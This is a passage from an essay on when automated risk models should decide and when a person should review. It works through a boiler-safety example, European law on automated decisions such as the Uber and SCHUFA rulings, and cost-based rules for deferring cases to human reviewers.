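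A model for a rare and grave harm can lead people to overrule it when it is right and to trust it when it is wrong. If the firm shuts off boilers at a risk threshold of 1 in 10,000, nearly all of those boilers would have harmed nobody. An engineer who follows up these cases will see one false alarm after another, and may start to overrule the model even though it is working as intended. Nearly every boiler that the model scores as safe is safe, so she will also get used to accepting low scores, including a score of 1 in a million for a boiler with a miswired sensor.

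## Reasons for a human decision that do not rest on accuracy, and laws that require one

Even if the boiler firm proved that its model predicts poisonings better than any engineer could, some people would object to letting the model decide, for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

The boiler example is too simple to illustrate some of these reasons, because the household that loses its heating is also the one in danger. Organisations often protect some people by restricting someone else. Suppose the firm also scores the self-employed fitters who install its boilers, and stops sending work to any fitter whose estimated chance of causing a death in the next year is above a limit. A fitter who loses his work this way, the households he would have visited and the wider public may all want a person to have made the decision, but not all for the same reasons.

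### Someone to answer for the decision

If the fitter loses his livelihood, or if the firm keeps him on and a family dies, somebody ought to explain why and take any blame. A manager can at least be questioned at an inquest, but software can make it hard to find the person responsible. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* cites Helen Nissenbaum's argument that software disperses accountability because nobody seems to have made the decision.

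The best reply is that people can answer for the rule instead of each case. In 2016 the German transport minister appointed an Ethics Commission of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and others to write ethical guidelines for automated cars. Its report, *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), concludes that accountability moves from the motorist to the companies that make and operate the system, and to the bodies responsible for the policy and legal decisions behind it. At the boiler firm, that would include whoever approved the model and its limit. It may make more sense to hold that person accountable than a reviewer on the night shift, because the approver can change the rule.

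This can still leave nobody to blame for a death. The commission compares automated cars with airbags. If an airbag inflates improperly and kills someone, that is a wrong, but the manufacturer isn't liable if it took every reasonable step to minimise the risk. A bereaved family may find this hard to accept. A human decision wouldn't necessarily help them, because an engineer who made a reasonable judgement that turned out badly isn't to blame either. In both cases the family can demand an account of what happened. The commission wanted cars to record whether the driver or the system was in control, and suggested an independent public agency to learn from accidents.

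The people harmed and the public have a claim to someone who is answerable. That claim is a stronger reason to keep good records and put a named person in charge of the rule than to have a person decide every case. A human decision also doesn't guarantee that anyone will answer for a mistake. People made every decision when British courts, over about twenty years, convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud on the basis of flawed software.

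### A hearing and a reason

The fitter's most obvious complaint is that nobody asked him what happened. Perhaps two of his customers fell ill because a roofer blocked their flues after the fitter had left. A hearing would bring that out, but a form might miss it. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes an assessor who was judging whether a sick amputee should get a state-funded carer. The assessor had to fill in a field about foot problems, and entered that there were none because of the amputation.

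But those reasons concern accuracy. To set them aside, suppose the firm knows that hearings never change the result. Many people would say that it still owes the fitter a hearing, because it is ending his livelihood and he can understand and dispute its reasons. An explanation would also help him decide what to do next, such as whether to retrain or give up the kind of job that raised his score.

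One reply is that people are black boxes too. A manager who stops giving a fitter work may not know why she did it, and may sincerely give a reason she came up with afterwards. The firm can rerun a program without those two complaints and tell the fitter whether he would have kept his work, but a manager can't reliably say what she would have decided without them.

The textbook chapter rejects the comparison because automated systems mostly replace organisations, which already have rules, appeals and duties to explain, rather than one person's private judgement. It quotes Katherine Strandburg, a legal scholar, who argues that organisations require their staff to give reasons because people are inscrutable and prone to error. On this view, a stated reason is useful because others can check it against the facts and earlier cases, even if it does not accurately describe the person's thought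 process. The opacity of human reasoning is therefore a good argument for requiring explanations from people and programs alike.

This answer supports giving the fitter a hearing and a reason, but it doesn't settle who should decide. A program with a published rule, an exact explanation and a person to hear appeals might satisfy him better than a manager who gives no reason. The firm also can't hold a hearing before it shuts off a boiler that may kill someone tonight, but it could suspend the fitter for two days and talk to him before doing anything permanent.

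Companies often refuse to explain their models. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after considering his scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending. Its maker treats the calculation as a trade secret, and in 2016 the state's supreme court decided that Loomis had no right to see it. In March 2021, by contrast, an Amsterdam court ordered the ride-hailing company Ola to explain the logic behind a fully automated decision, the first time a Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021).

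The household in danger may want to decide for itself, which goes further than a hearing. The German commission thinks people must remain free to make decisions that are objectively unreasonable. It contrasts a care robot that lays out a patient's medicine with one that forces him to take it, and states that "there is no ethical rule that always places safety before freedom". An adult who lives alone and understands the danger could therefore reasonably ask the firm to leave her boiler on. A landlord couldn't ask this on behalf of his tenants, and neither could the fitter, because other people bear the risk of his work.

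### Judging a person by other people's records

Loomis also argued that he had a right to an individual sentence, and that his COMPAS score was based on what other people had done. The court suggested that this would be a problem if the score determined the sentence, but allowed the judge to use it as one factor among several. The fitter could make the same complaint, since the firm's only evidence about his future is what happened with fitters like him.

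But people also judge by comparison. A manager who trusts the fitter because he seems conscientious is relying on what she has seen of other conscientious people, and her sample is smaller than the model's. Using facts about a group isn't always unfair. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments vaccinated people with respiratory conditions early because others with those conditions had been more likely to become seriously ill. Few people thought this failed to treat them as individuals, and ignoring their condition would have been worse. If treating someone as an individual means taking the relevant facts about him into account, a model that uses 200 facts may do it better than a manager who remembers ten.

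A narrower form of the objection concerns facts that a person couldn't have changed. T. M. Scanlon, a contractualist philosopher, argues that when a policy burdens some people for the sake of others, those people should have a good enough chance to avoid the burden by choosing appropriately. The Opioid Risk Tool, a questionnaire from 2005, scores how likely a patient is to misuse opioid painkillers, and a woman's score goes up if she was sexually abused before adolescence. The tool was meant to get doctors to watch high-scoring patients more carefully, but some doctors have used it to refuse them the drugs. A woman who loses pain relief because she was abused had no chance to avoid that burden through her own choices.

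That is a strong objection to the question on the form, but not to automation, because a doctor who held the same fact against her without a form would wrong her just as much. The designers can delete the question, but nobody can make a doctor forget the fact. If the fact does help to predict misuse, deleting the question means missing some people who will come to harm, so someone still has to decide whether fairness to these women justifies missing them.

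A different objection is that a prediction about someone's conduct treats his choices as already made. The fitter may feel that the firm has punished him for carelessness he hasn't committed and could still avoid. I would count this as his most serious complaint if it applied only to machines, but a manager who dropped him on a hunch would do the same thing to him. It is better seen as a reason to prefer milder measures, such as inspecting his work. The households he visits don't share the complaint, because they have no reason to object to a statistical judgement and good reason to want an accurate one.

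The German commission went further on personal facts, strictly prohibiting any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. Christoph Lütge, one of its members, bases this on human dignity in TUM's *World’s first ethical guidelines for automated driving*. The Munich planner does not use age or gender either. A blanket ban would do harm in the boiler case, because the firm has to know when a resident is too frail for a cold night. The firm would use such information for the resident's own benefit, to weigh two risks to her, whereas a car would use it to choose between her and another victim.

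### Choices between lives

The commission's best-known claim is its eighth guideline, which states that a genuine dilemma, such as a choice between one human life and another, depends on the actual situation, including unpredictable behaviour by the people involved. The commission concludes that nobody can standardise such choices in advance or program them in a way that is beyond ethical question.

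The commission illustrates this with a car on a hillside road where several children are playing. A human driver could go over the cliff and die, or drive on and risk killing the children. If the car is automated, a programmer has to decide long beforehand, in general terms, what it should do. The commission objects that even if the programmer decides correctly, someone other than the driver has decided whether the driver lives. It also cites German law, under which a driver who kills one person in an emergency to save others acts unlawfully but isn't necessarily culpable. A court judges culpability afterwards, based on the circumstances of the case, and the commission doubts that anyone could turn such judgements into instructions for a machine.

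Yet the commission wrote several rules of its own. One requires cars to damage property or injure animals if this prevents injury to a person. The commission knew of exceptions, such as a crash that causes an oil spill or cuts off a city's electricity, but kept the rule because it was feasible and would reduce accidents in most cases. It also accepted that manufacturers might program cars to minimise the number of people hurt. It argued, as people do about vaccination, that a program which lowers the risk to every road user equally is in everyone's interest before any crash happens.

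The condition "in equal measure" is hard to meet. In the Munich simulations, compared with the planner with no risk term, the combined planner caused about 23% less harm to the automated car's side and about 65% less to everyone else. Those figures are totals, not each person's risk, but they suggest that even a program that helps everyone will help some people much more than others. A condition that nobody's risk should rise would be easier to meet and seems to preserve the point of the argument.

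The commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It could not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in immediate danger and the only question is how many to save. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) examines Germany's Autonomous Driving Act of 2021, which the commission's report helped bring about. The act gives human life the highest priority and forbids weighing lives by personal characteristics, but it too leaves open whom a car should save.

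A driverless car can't leave the choice to a person. If programmers write no rule for the hillside, the car will still go somewhere, following instructions they wrote for other purposes. The commission says that the car must keep control in an emergency if there is no time to hand it over. For cars, the commission's argument limits what programmers may write, but it can't make a human decision possible. The argument is stronger at the boiler firm, where an engineer usually has at least a few minutes to decide.

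The main argument for a fixed rule is consistency. Two managers may judge fitters with identical records differently and let only one keep his work, whereas a fixed rule treats them alike. Fitters, customers and regulators can also read the rule and argue about it before it hurts anybody, which they can't do with a limit that exists only in a manager's head.

Consistency alone doesn't make a decision legitimate. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* gives the example of a coach who always picks runners by the colour of their shoes. His rule is consistent, but he has no good reason for it. Inconsistency between firms can protect people from a bad rule, because a fitter rejected by an unfair manager at one firm can try another. If all the firms buy the same model, the same mistake will shut him out everywhere.

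The commission may be right about rules but wrong about what machines can do, because a program can also learn from past decisions whose rule nobody wrote down. But people can't read and debate such a program as they can a written rule. Supporters of automation can say that a system follows a rule open to inspection, or that it has learned what people couldn't put into words, but it is difficult to claim both.

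The person a rule might sacrifice has the strongest claim to a human decision, along with the public, which has an interest in deciding such matters openly. Someone who only wants to be as safe as possible should prefer whichever method lowers her risk.

### The right in Article 22

European law gives some of these claims legal force. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point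 of view and contest the decision.

These are the fitter's claims to a hearing. The article is much less useful to a family if the model wrongly scores their boiler as safe. They might argue that leaving the boiler on was also an automated decision about them, but they would first have to know that the model had scored it.

An organisation does not necessarily avoid the article by having one company calculate the score and another act on it. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had turned down a loan applicant with a poor SCHUFA score, and SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. If the Court had accepted this, the applicant would have had to seek an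 explanation from the lender, which couldn't explain the score.

If the boiler firm bought its fitters' scores from a supplier, the supplier could therefore fall under Article 22 even though a manager at the firm made the final decision. The Court didn't say exactly how much the manager must rely on the score for this to apply. According to the German court that referred the case, an inadequate score led the bank to refuse in almost every case, so it is arguable whether the ruling covers a manager who departs from the score one time in five.

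### When a human review is only symbolic

In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court ruled on Uber's closure of four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber's software had flagged them using dozens of rules, and Uber said that two members of a risk team then investigated each case. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* explains that the court accepted a unanimous decision by two specialised employees as meaningful human intervention.

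The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023, finding that the decisions about three of the drivers were solely automated and broke Article 22. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's commentary, Uber hadn't explained how its staff influenced the result, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, quotes the finding that Uber's reviews weren't "much more than a purely symbolic act". WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the review team worked in Kraków, and that the court had no examples or figures for drivers the team had spoken to before deciding whether to close their accounts permanently.

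The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, which made it plausible that a person had really been involved in the decision. WageIndicator reports that, in a companion case, the court required Uber to give drivers enough information to understand or challenge a decision. Uber was slow to comply with the rulings, and Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* records a penalty of €584,000 that October.

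BDK Advokati concludes that a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, must consider all the relevant data, and must give the person a real opportunity to respond beforehand. These requirements don't measure whether reviewers decide correctly, so a company that complies with Article 22 has shown that it listens to people but not that its decisions are safe. A poor judge of character who interviewed every driver might pass the test, and two employees who always agreed with excellent software might fail it without ever making a mistake.

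The rule can also conflict with acting quickly. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated deactivations of drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator that received the original complaint, explains that the fine covers temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and both temporary and permanent ones for low ratings. The authority found that no human had intervened, and it counted even the temporary deactivations as significant because drivers couldn't earn money through Uber during them.

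Uber disputes much of this. It says it never automated permanent deactivations, according to Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 966 million automating driver suspensions*, and that the suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. It has appealed, and the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* notes there is no final judicial decision yet. If the authority's reading stands, a firm that wants to suspend someone overnight to protect other people will need a person on duty who can make the decision, unless one of the exceptions applies.

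### Laws about designers and insurers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and the management of workers, so the fitter's score would probably qualify.

Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the act generally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

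These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as lifts and medical devices. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect that July, as the National Law Review reported.

Article 22 gives an individual a right she can enforce in court. Article 14 imposes a duty to build systems properly, which protects the public, including people who never learn that a model scored them. It doesn't require a person to decide each case, and someone who is able to stop a system may not know when to do so. The reviewers in the previous section's experiments could also disregard the computer, but they often followed it when it was wrong.

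California has a stricter rule for health insurance. Since January 2025, a law that its sponsors called the Physicians Make Decisions Act has barred insurers' software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may decide whether care is medically necessary, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. The software also may not base its determination solely on a group dataset, a limit that reflects the objection to judging one person by other people's records.

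In this case the claim belongs to the person at risk, since a patient who doesn't get treatment may die. The rule restricts only software that would take away care, so insurers may still approve a treatment automatically. This fits the asymmetry between overrides that add protection and those that remove it, and it costs less than having a clinician review every decision.

A clinician's signature can be as symbolic as the work of Uber's risk team. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a large American insurer, had used a program to help reject over 300,000 payment claims in two months, taking an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and said the reviews took place after patients had been treated. At that speed, though, no doctor could have considered a patient's circumstances. California's law addresses this by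 requiring the clinician to review the patient's history, but a regulator would need records of how she reviewed it to know whether she had.

### Who gets the blame

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks such laws can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they mostly rely on people to catch an algorithm's errors, which the evidence suggests people can't do reliably. A government can then adopt a flawed system and point to the human reviewer as its safeguard, even though the reviewer doesn't make the system much safer.

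Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one for this decision at all and to produce evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. His criticism applies most strongly to reviewers whose job is to catch errors. It applies less to someone whose job is to listen to the fitter, because she can do that well even if she rarely spots a wrong score.

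M. C. Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how a human reviewer can take the blame for a failure over which they had little control. Elish compares the reviewer to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that the reviewer protects the technology's reputation. She found this pattern in accounts of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, where public attention focused more on the operators and pilots than on the systems they were struggling to understand.

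In a later, less clear-cut example, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone, and American investigators named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. They also found that the software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and that Uber had supervised its safety drivers poorly. Prosecutors decided that Uber wasn't criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

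The operator did do something wrong, and a bad system does not excuse every operator. But a firm that wants somebody to be answerable can easily end up blaming the person who had the least say in how the system works. If a reviewer at the boiler firm approves 480 low scores in a shift and one of them belongs to a miswired boiler that kills someone, the log will show her name next to the death, but not who chose the sensor or who decided that one minute was long enough to check each boiler.

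## Choosing which cases go to a person, and how that person should work

A reviewer who approves 480 boilers in an eight-hour shift has one minute for each, which is not long enough to ring the household and ask how everyone feels. With twenty boilers, she would have 24 minutes for each and could find out much more. The boiler firm therefore has to choose which cases to send her. The boilers with the highest scores may be ones it should never send her, even though sending them sounds sensible.

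### Chow's rule

Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970, is the classic rule for withholding an automatic decision. In the version that Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) give in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, a right answer carries none, and withholding an answer carries a penalty of *c*, which is less than one half. The program should answer only when the probability of its most likely answer is above 1 − *c*. For example, if that probability is 70%, answering has an expected penalty of 0.3, so the program should withhold the answer when *c* is below 0.3.

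For a yes-or-no question, this means the program withholds its answer whenever the probability of "yes" is between *c* and 1 − *c*. If *c* is 0.2, the program answers "yes" above 80% and "no" below 20%, and leaves the cases in between to a person.

In this form, the rule treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If the boiler firm assigned 500 to every mistake and 25 to a review, *c* would be 0.05. The firm would then send its reviewer the boilers with a risk between 5% and 95%, and would leave a boiler on without review even if it had a 4% chance of killing someone tonight.

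The rule also assumes that the probabilities are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) showed that when the probabilities are wrong, the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and withheld answers. The paper proposed a separate threshold for each possible answer and reported better results on remote-sensing images. The boiler firm would need separate thresholds even if its probabilities were right, because one of its mistakes is ten thousand times as bad as the other.

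### Which boilers are worth reviewing

The firm should defer a case only if review costs less in expectation than either automatic action. Let *r* be the price of a review, *m* the share of real dangers the reviewer misses and *f* the share of safe boilers she wrongly shuts off. With *p*, *C* and *L* as in the break-even formula, and counting a justified shut-off as free, the three expected costs are:

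- leaving the boiler on: *p* × *L*
- shutting it off: (1 − *p*) × *C*
- review: *r* + *m* × *p* × *L* + *f* × (1 − *p*) × *C*

Suppose a review costs 25 and the reviewer is always right. Leaving a boiler on costs more than 25 on average if its risk is above 25 / 5,000,000, or 1 in 200,000. Shutting it off costs more than 25 on average if there is more than a 5% chance that it is safe. So a perfect reviewer should see every boiler with a risk between 1 in 200,000 and 95%.

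Now suppose she misses 10% of the real dangers and wrongly shuts off 5% of the safe boilers. A review then costs 25 for her time, about 25 for needless shut-offs, and a tenth of the expected loss from leaving the boiler on. She should see only the boilers whose risk is between about 1 in 90,000 and 1 in 1,100.

| Risk tonight | Leave on | Shut off | Fallible reviewer | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
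| 1 in 1,000,000 | 5 | 500 | 51 | Leave on |
| 1 in 50,000 | 100 | 500 | 60 | Review |
| 1 in 10,000 | 500 | 500 | 100 | Review |
| 1 in 2,000 | 2,500 | 500 | 300 | Review |
| 1 in 500 | 10,000 | 499 | 1,050 | Shut off |
| 1 in 10 | 500,000 | 450 | 50,048 | Shut off |

If the risk is above 1 in 1,100, the system should shut the boiler off at once. The reviewer misses one real danger in ten, so sending her a case with a 1 in 10 risk would, on average, be over a hundred times as expensive as a shut-off.

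Her wages barely affect the upper limit. If she worked for nothing, the limit would rise only to about 1 in 1,050. When she calls a boiler safe, its estimated risk falls to roughly a tenth of what it was, so a boiler that started at 1 in 500 would still be at about 1 in 4,700. That is above the firm's threshold of 1 in 10,000, so the firm should shut it off whatever she thinks.

Doctors make the same comparison when they decide whether to order a test. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), by Pauker and Kassirer, derives two limits on the probability of disease. The doctor should do nothing below the lower limit, test between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* shows how to calculate both limits when the test is imperfect. A discussion of the method from the National Academies Press gives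 the example of an exercise test that leaves the probability of disease at 98% if the result is abnormal and 76% if it is normal. A doctor who would treat at 76% would treat after either result, so she doesn't need the test.

Few boilers should fall inside the firm's review range. At the British death rate, a firm with a million boilers expects one death in about 4,700 nights. If its model is well calibrated, the estimates for all the boilers must add up to about 1 in 4,700 on an average night, so at most 19 boilers can be at 1 in 90,000 or above. If the model sends the reviewer hundreds of boilers every night, many of their scores must be too high.

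### Learning to defer

These limits assume that the reviewer is equally reliable on every boiler. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed a method without that assumption, called *learning to defer*. Under rules like Chow's, the program incurs a fixed penalty for every case it passes on. Learning to defer replaces that penalty with the expected loss from the person who receives the case. The two approaches are provably equivalent if the person does equally well on every case, for instance because she is always right.

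Their example is a program that detects melanoma but is poor at recognising the kind without pigment. Under Chow's rule, it would hand those cases over to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the program should decide despite being unsure. If the doctor knows the illness well or can run extra tests, the program should hand over even cases it is fairly confident about. If the doctor is biased against a group of patients, it should hand over that group's cases less often.

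Suppose the boiler firm's reviewer misses 60% of the dangers in one old type of boiler because she can't judge its flue over the phone. For that type, the range worth reviewing shrinks to between about 1 in 40,000 and 1 in 6,700.

Madras and colleagues found that deferring models made the combined system more accurate, fairer or both. However, they used partly artificial data and simulated decision-makers, because real records of people's decisions were hard to obtain. Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) gave the training a firmer mathematical basis. When all errors count equally, the best possible rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the program to be right about the case, and their method leads to this rule with enough data.

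People's reliability also changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of healthy scans they correctly cleared fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. If the boiler reviewer's accuracy on safe boilers fell by the same number of percentage points, she would wrongly shut off 16% of them instead of 5%. By late morning, she should then be sent only boilers with a risk of at least about 1 in 43,000.

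The program that Mou's team trained tracks whether the expert's recent answers were right, and passes her fewer cases when her accuracy drops. It did better than standard methods at classifying pictures, reading chest X-rays and detecting hate speech, again with simulated experts. The boiler firm would struggle to copy it, because the firm rarely finds out whether its reviewer was right. If she leaves a boiler on and nobody dies, she may have judged the risk correctly, or she may have made a mistake that happened to cause no harm.

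### What happened in breast screening

Breast screening offers better evidence, because cancers are common enough to count. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* simulated deferral on past scans, 4,463 with cancer and 100,055 without. Working alone, the AI did worse than a radiologist, by 2.6 percentage points on the share of cancers detected and 2.0 points on the share of healthy scans cleared. When the same AI decided only the 63% of scans it was confident about and referred the rest, the combination did better than a radiologist alone, by 2.6 points on cancers and 1.0 point on healthy scans. So a program that is worse than a person on average can still improve the results if it refers the right cases.

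A simulation can't show how radiologists would behave if they knew the program had already sorted the scans. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers a similar arrangement in ordinary practice, with more than 460,000 women and 119 radiologists in Germany. The AI labelled scans it confidently rated as normal and, as a safety net, flagged those it confidently rated as suspicious. It gave no prediction for the rest.

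A Swedish trial gave the scans with the highest risk scores more human attention, which seems to contradict the boiler sums. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, an AI scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compares this system with the standard one, in which two radiologists read every scan. The trial's main measure was the number of cancers found between screenings, which include those the screening missed. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 without it.

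The Swedish design makes sense if a high score is far from conclusive and the next step is unpleasant for the patient. Suppose the boiler firm also uses two reviewers, and leaves a boiler on only if both independently call it safe. Together they miss 1% of the dangerous boilers, but wrongly shut off nearly 10% of the safe ones. At 25 each, two reviewers are better value than one for risks above about 1 in 9,200, and the upper limit for review rises from 1 in 1,100 to about 1 in 126. So the more dangerous boilers in the range should get two reviewers, as the highest-scoring scans did in Sweden. The benefit disappears if both reviewers rely on the same miswired sensor, because they will miss the same dangers.

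### Other reasons to involve a person

A score near the threshold is one reason to ask a person. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls such a case *ambiguous*, and calls a case *novel* if it is too unlike the examples the model learned from. A model can give a new design of boiler a confident score of 1 in a million because it has no data on how that design fails. That score falls outside the review range, so the firm needs a separate check for unfamiliar boilers before it relies on the score. The paper describes such checks and notes that strange inputs can come from broken sensors, gradual changes in the world or deliberate attempts to mislead the model.

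A filter that picks out unfamiliar cases has two weaknesses. The reviewer may not have seen the new boiler before either, in which case an engineer with a gas analyser would be more useful than a colleague who can only telephone. A faulty input may also look ordinary, as the miswired sensor's reading does, so the firm still has to inspect some low-scoring boilers at random.

Some facts come out only in conversation, such as a headache that began after the refit or a barbecue in the hall. Madras and colleagues assume in their method that the person has information the program lacks. But the firm must decide whom to ring before it knows what they will say. It should ring only where the answer could change the decision. That rules out most boilers at 1 in a billion, and also a boiler at 1 in 10 unless the answer would be very strong evidence. A text message can ask whether anyone has a headache,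 and a language model can ask follow-up questions, so the need for a conversation isn't always a reason to have a person decide. A person is more useful if the resident is confused or frightened, or if someone has to go and look.

When one option can be undone, the firm should take it first and then have a person review the case. It can shut off a boiler that is above its threshold and have someone ring about restoring the heating, or suspend a fitter before deciding whether to drop him. This works better than the common proposal to require human review before any irreversible action, because leaving a boiler on while waiting for a reviewer can be irreversible too. Where neither option can be undone, as with the frail resident who may die of cold, a person should look at the case quickly, because the harm from either mistake far outweighs the effort of a review.

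Disputed values are a weaker reason for deferring a case to a person than they seem. Suppose the public disagrees about how much cold a household should bear to avoid a 1 in 20,000 risk of death. If the firm leaves the question to whoever is on duty, households with identical boilers will get different treatment. *The threshold model revisited* suggests that this happens in medicine, where doctors probably act on different thresholds, which contributes to the large variation in how they treat similar patients. Someone with the authority to set the rule should settle such a dispute. The exception is a question that the person at risk should decide. If an adult who lives alone would rather accept the boiler's risk than go without heat, the firm can learn that only by asking her.

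### When there are more cases than staff

On a cold night, fifty boilers might fall in the review range when the reviewer has time for twenty. She should start with those near a risk of 1 in 10,000, where a review costs 100 and either automatic action costs 500, a saving of 400. The saving is 200 at a risk of 1 in 2,000 and 40 at 1 in 50,000, and it falls to nothing at both ends of the range. If the queue were sorted by risk, she would start with boilers where her review saves almost nothing.

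Harm can also happen while a boiler waits for review, because it is still running. If the danger is the same at every hour of a ten-hour night and each boiler waits an hour for the reviewer, a tenth of the harm may happen before she starts. The upper limit of the range then falls from 1 in 1,100 to about 1 in 2,100. The right review range therefore depends on the reviewer's workload. *To Defer or Not to Defer* (2026), on language models that can pass questions to a limited number of experts, similarly treats the downside of deferral as something that changes with the state of the system.

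Sorting cases can save a lot of staff time in screening. Radiologists' workload fell by 44% in interim results from the Swedish trial, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*.

A different problem arises when staff have a fixed allowance to last them a week or a year. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, consider a caseworker who places homeless households. She follows a standard rule, but has a limited number of overrides with which to move a household from an emergency shelter to scarce transitional housing. The best policy is to use an override now only if it gains at least

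*V*(*τ* − 1, *k*) − *V*(*τ* − 1, *k* − 1)

where *τ* is the number of periods left, counting this one, *k* is the number of overrides left, and *V* is the total welfare she can expect from that position. The difference is what the override would be worth if she saved it.

The model is about overrides rather than hours, but the reasoning applies to anything the firm has a fixed stock of, such as emergency visits by an engineer. Suppose a district has one visit left for two nights. In one district, the best use of a visit saves 100 on nine nights out of ten and 10,000 on the tenth. In another, it saves either 900 or 1,280, with equal chances. A visit kept for tomorrow would save 1,090 on average in either district, so the firm should send the engineer tonight only if the visit would save at least that much. It will hold the visit back 90% of the time in the first district and half the time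 in the second.

Pokharel and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of distributions, how often a caseworker should use an override depends only on the shape of the distribution of gains, so doubling every gain would change nothing. When a few cases matter far more than the rest, the caseworker should save overrides for those cases. Pokharel and colleagues expect to see this behaviour in settings like intensive care, where a rare override can prevent a disaster. Boiler deaths are an extreme example of such rare, serious cases.

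They also examined placements in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. When transitional places had opened up in the previous week, caseworkers were less likely to choose a shelter for a household they would usually have given a transitional place. The odds of departing from usual practice in either direction were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday. The researchers acknowledge that weekend staffing could explain the Monday pattern. The records can't show whether the departures helped anyone.

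The model assumes that the caseworker can see the gain from each override, but the boiler reviewer has to guess it. The model also assumes a fixed budget. If a reviewer is holding back visits that would each save more than another engineer costs, the firm should hire one.

### Ranking cases by what a decision would change

A risk score estimates what will happen if the firm leaves the boiler on. It gives no indication of how much a shut-off would help. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, propose estimating both. They write about bail, and sort defendants into four groups according to whether they would be rearrested after release and after a demand for cash bail. Applied to boilers, the groups are:

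- *safe*: nobody dies either way
- *preventable*: someone dies only if the boiler stays on
- *backlash*: someone dies only if the firm shuts it off, perhaps from cold
- *hopeless*: someone dies either way

A triage score gives the probability that a case belongs to each group. Suppose the Khans face a 1 in 5,000 risk of a death with their boiler on and 1 in a million with it off. Mrs Hall next door, who is frail, faces a 1 in 2,000 risk with her boiler on and 1 in 2,100 with it off. Her risk with the boiler on is more than twice theirs, but a shut-off would reduce it by only 1 in 42,000, compared with about 1 in 5,000 for the Khans. If a death is valued as a loss of 5,000,000, shutting off the Khans' boiler prevents an expected loss of about 995, and shutting off Mrs Hall's prevents about 119. If each shut-off costs 500, the firm should shut off the Khans' boiler and leave Mrs Hall's on.

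Mrs Hall's case still needs a person most, because both automatic actions leave her in danger and somebody might find her a warm room. A ranking of cases by what a decision would change should therefore include everything a reviewer could do, not just the two positions of the valve. Imai's team extend their method to cases with more than two options and consider that extension important. They note that with only two decisions and two outcomes, an ordinary table of losses can give the same ranking of policies.

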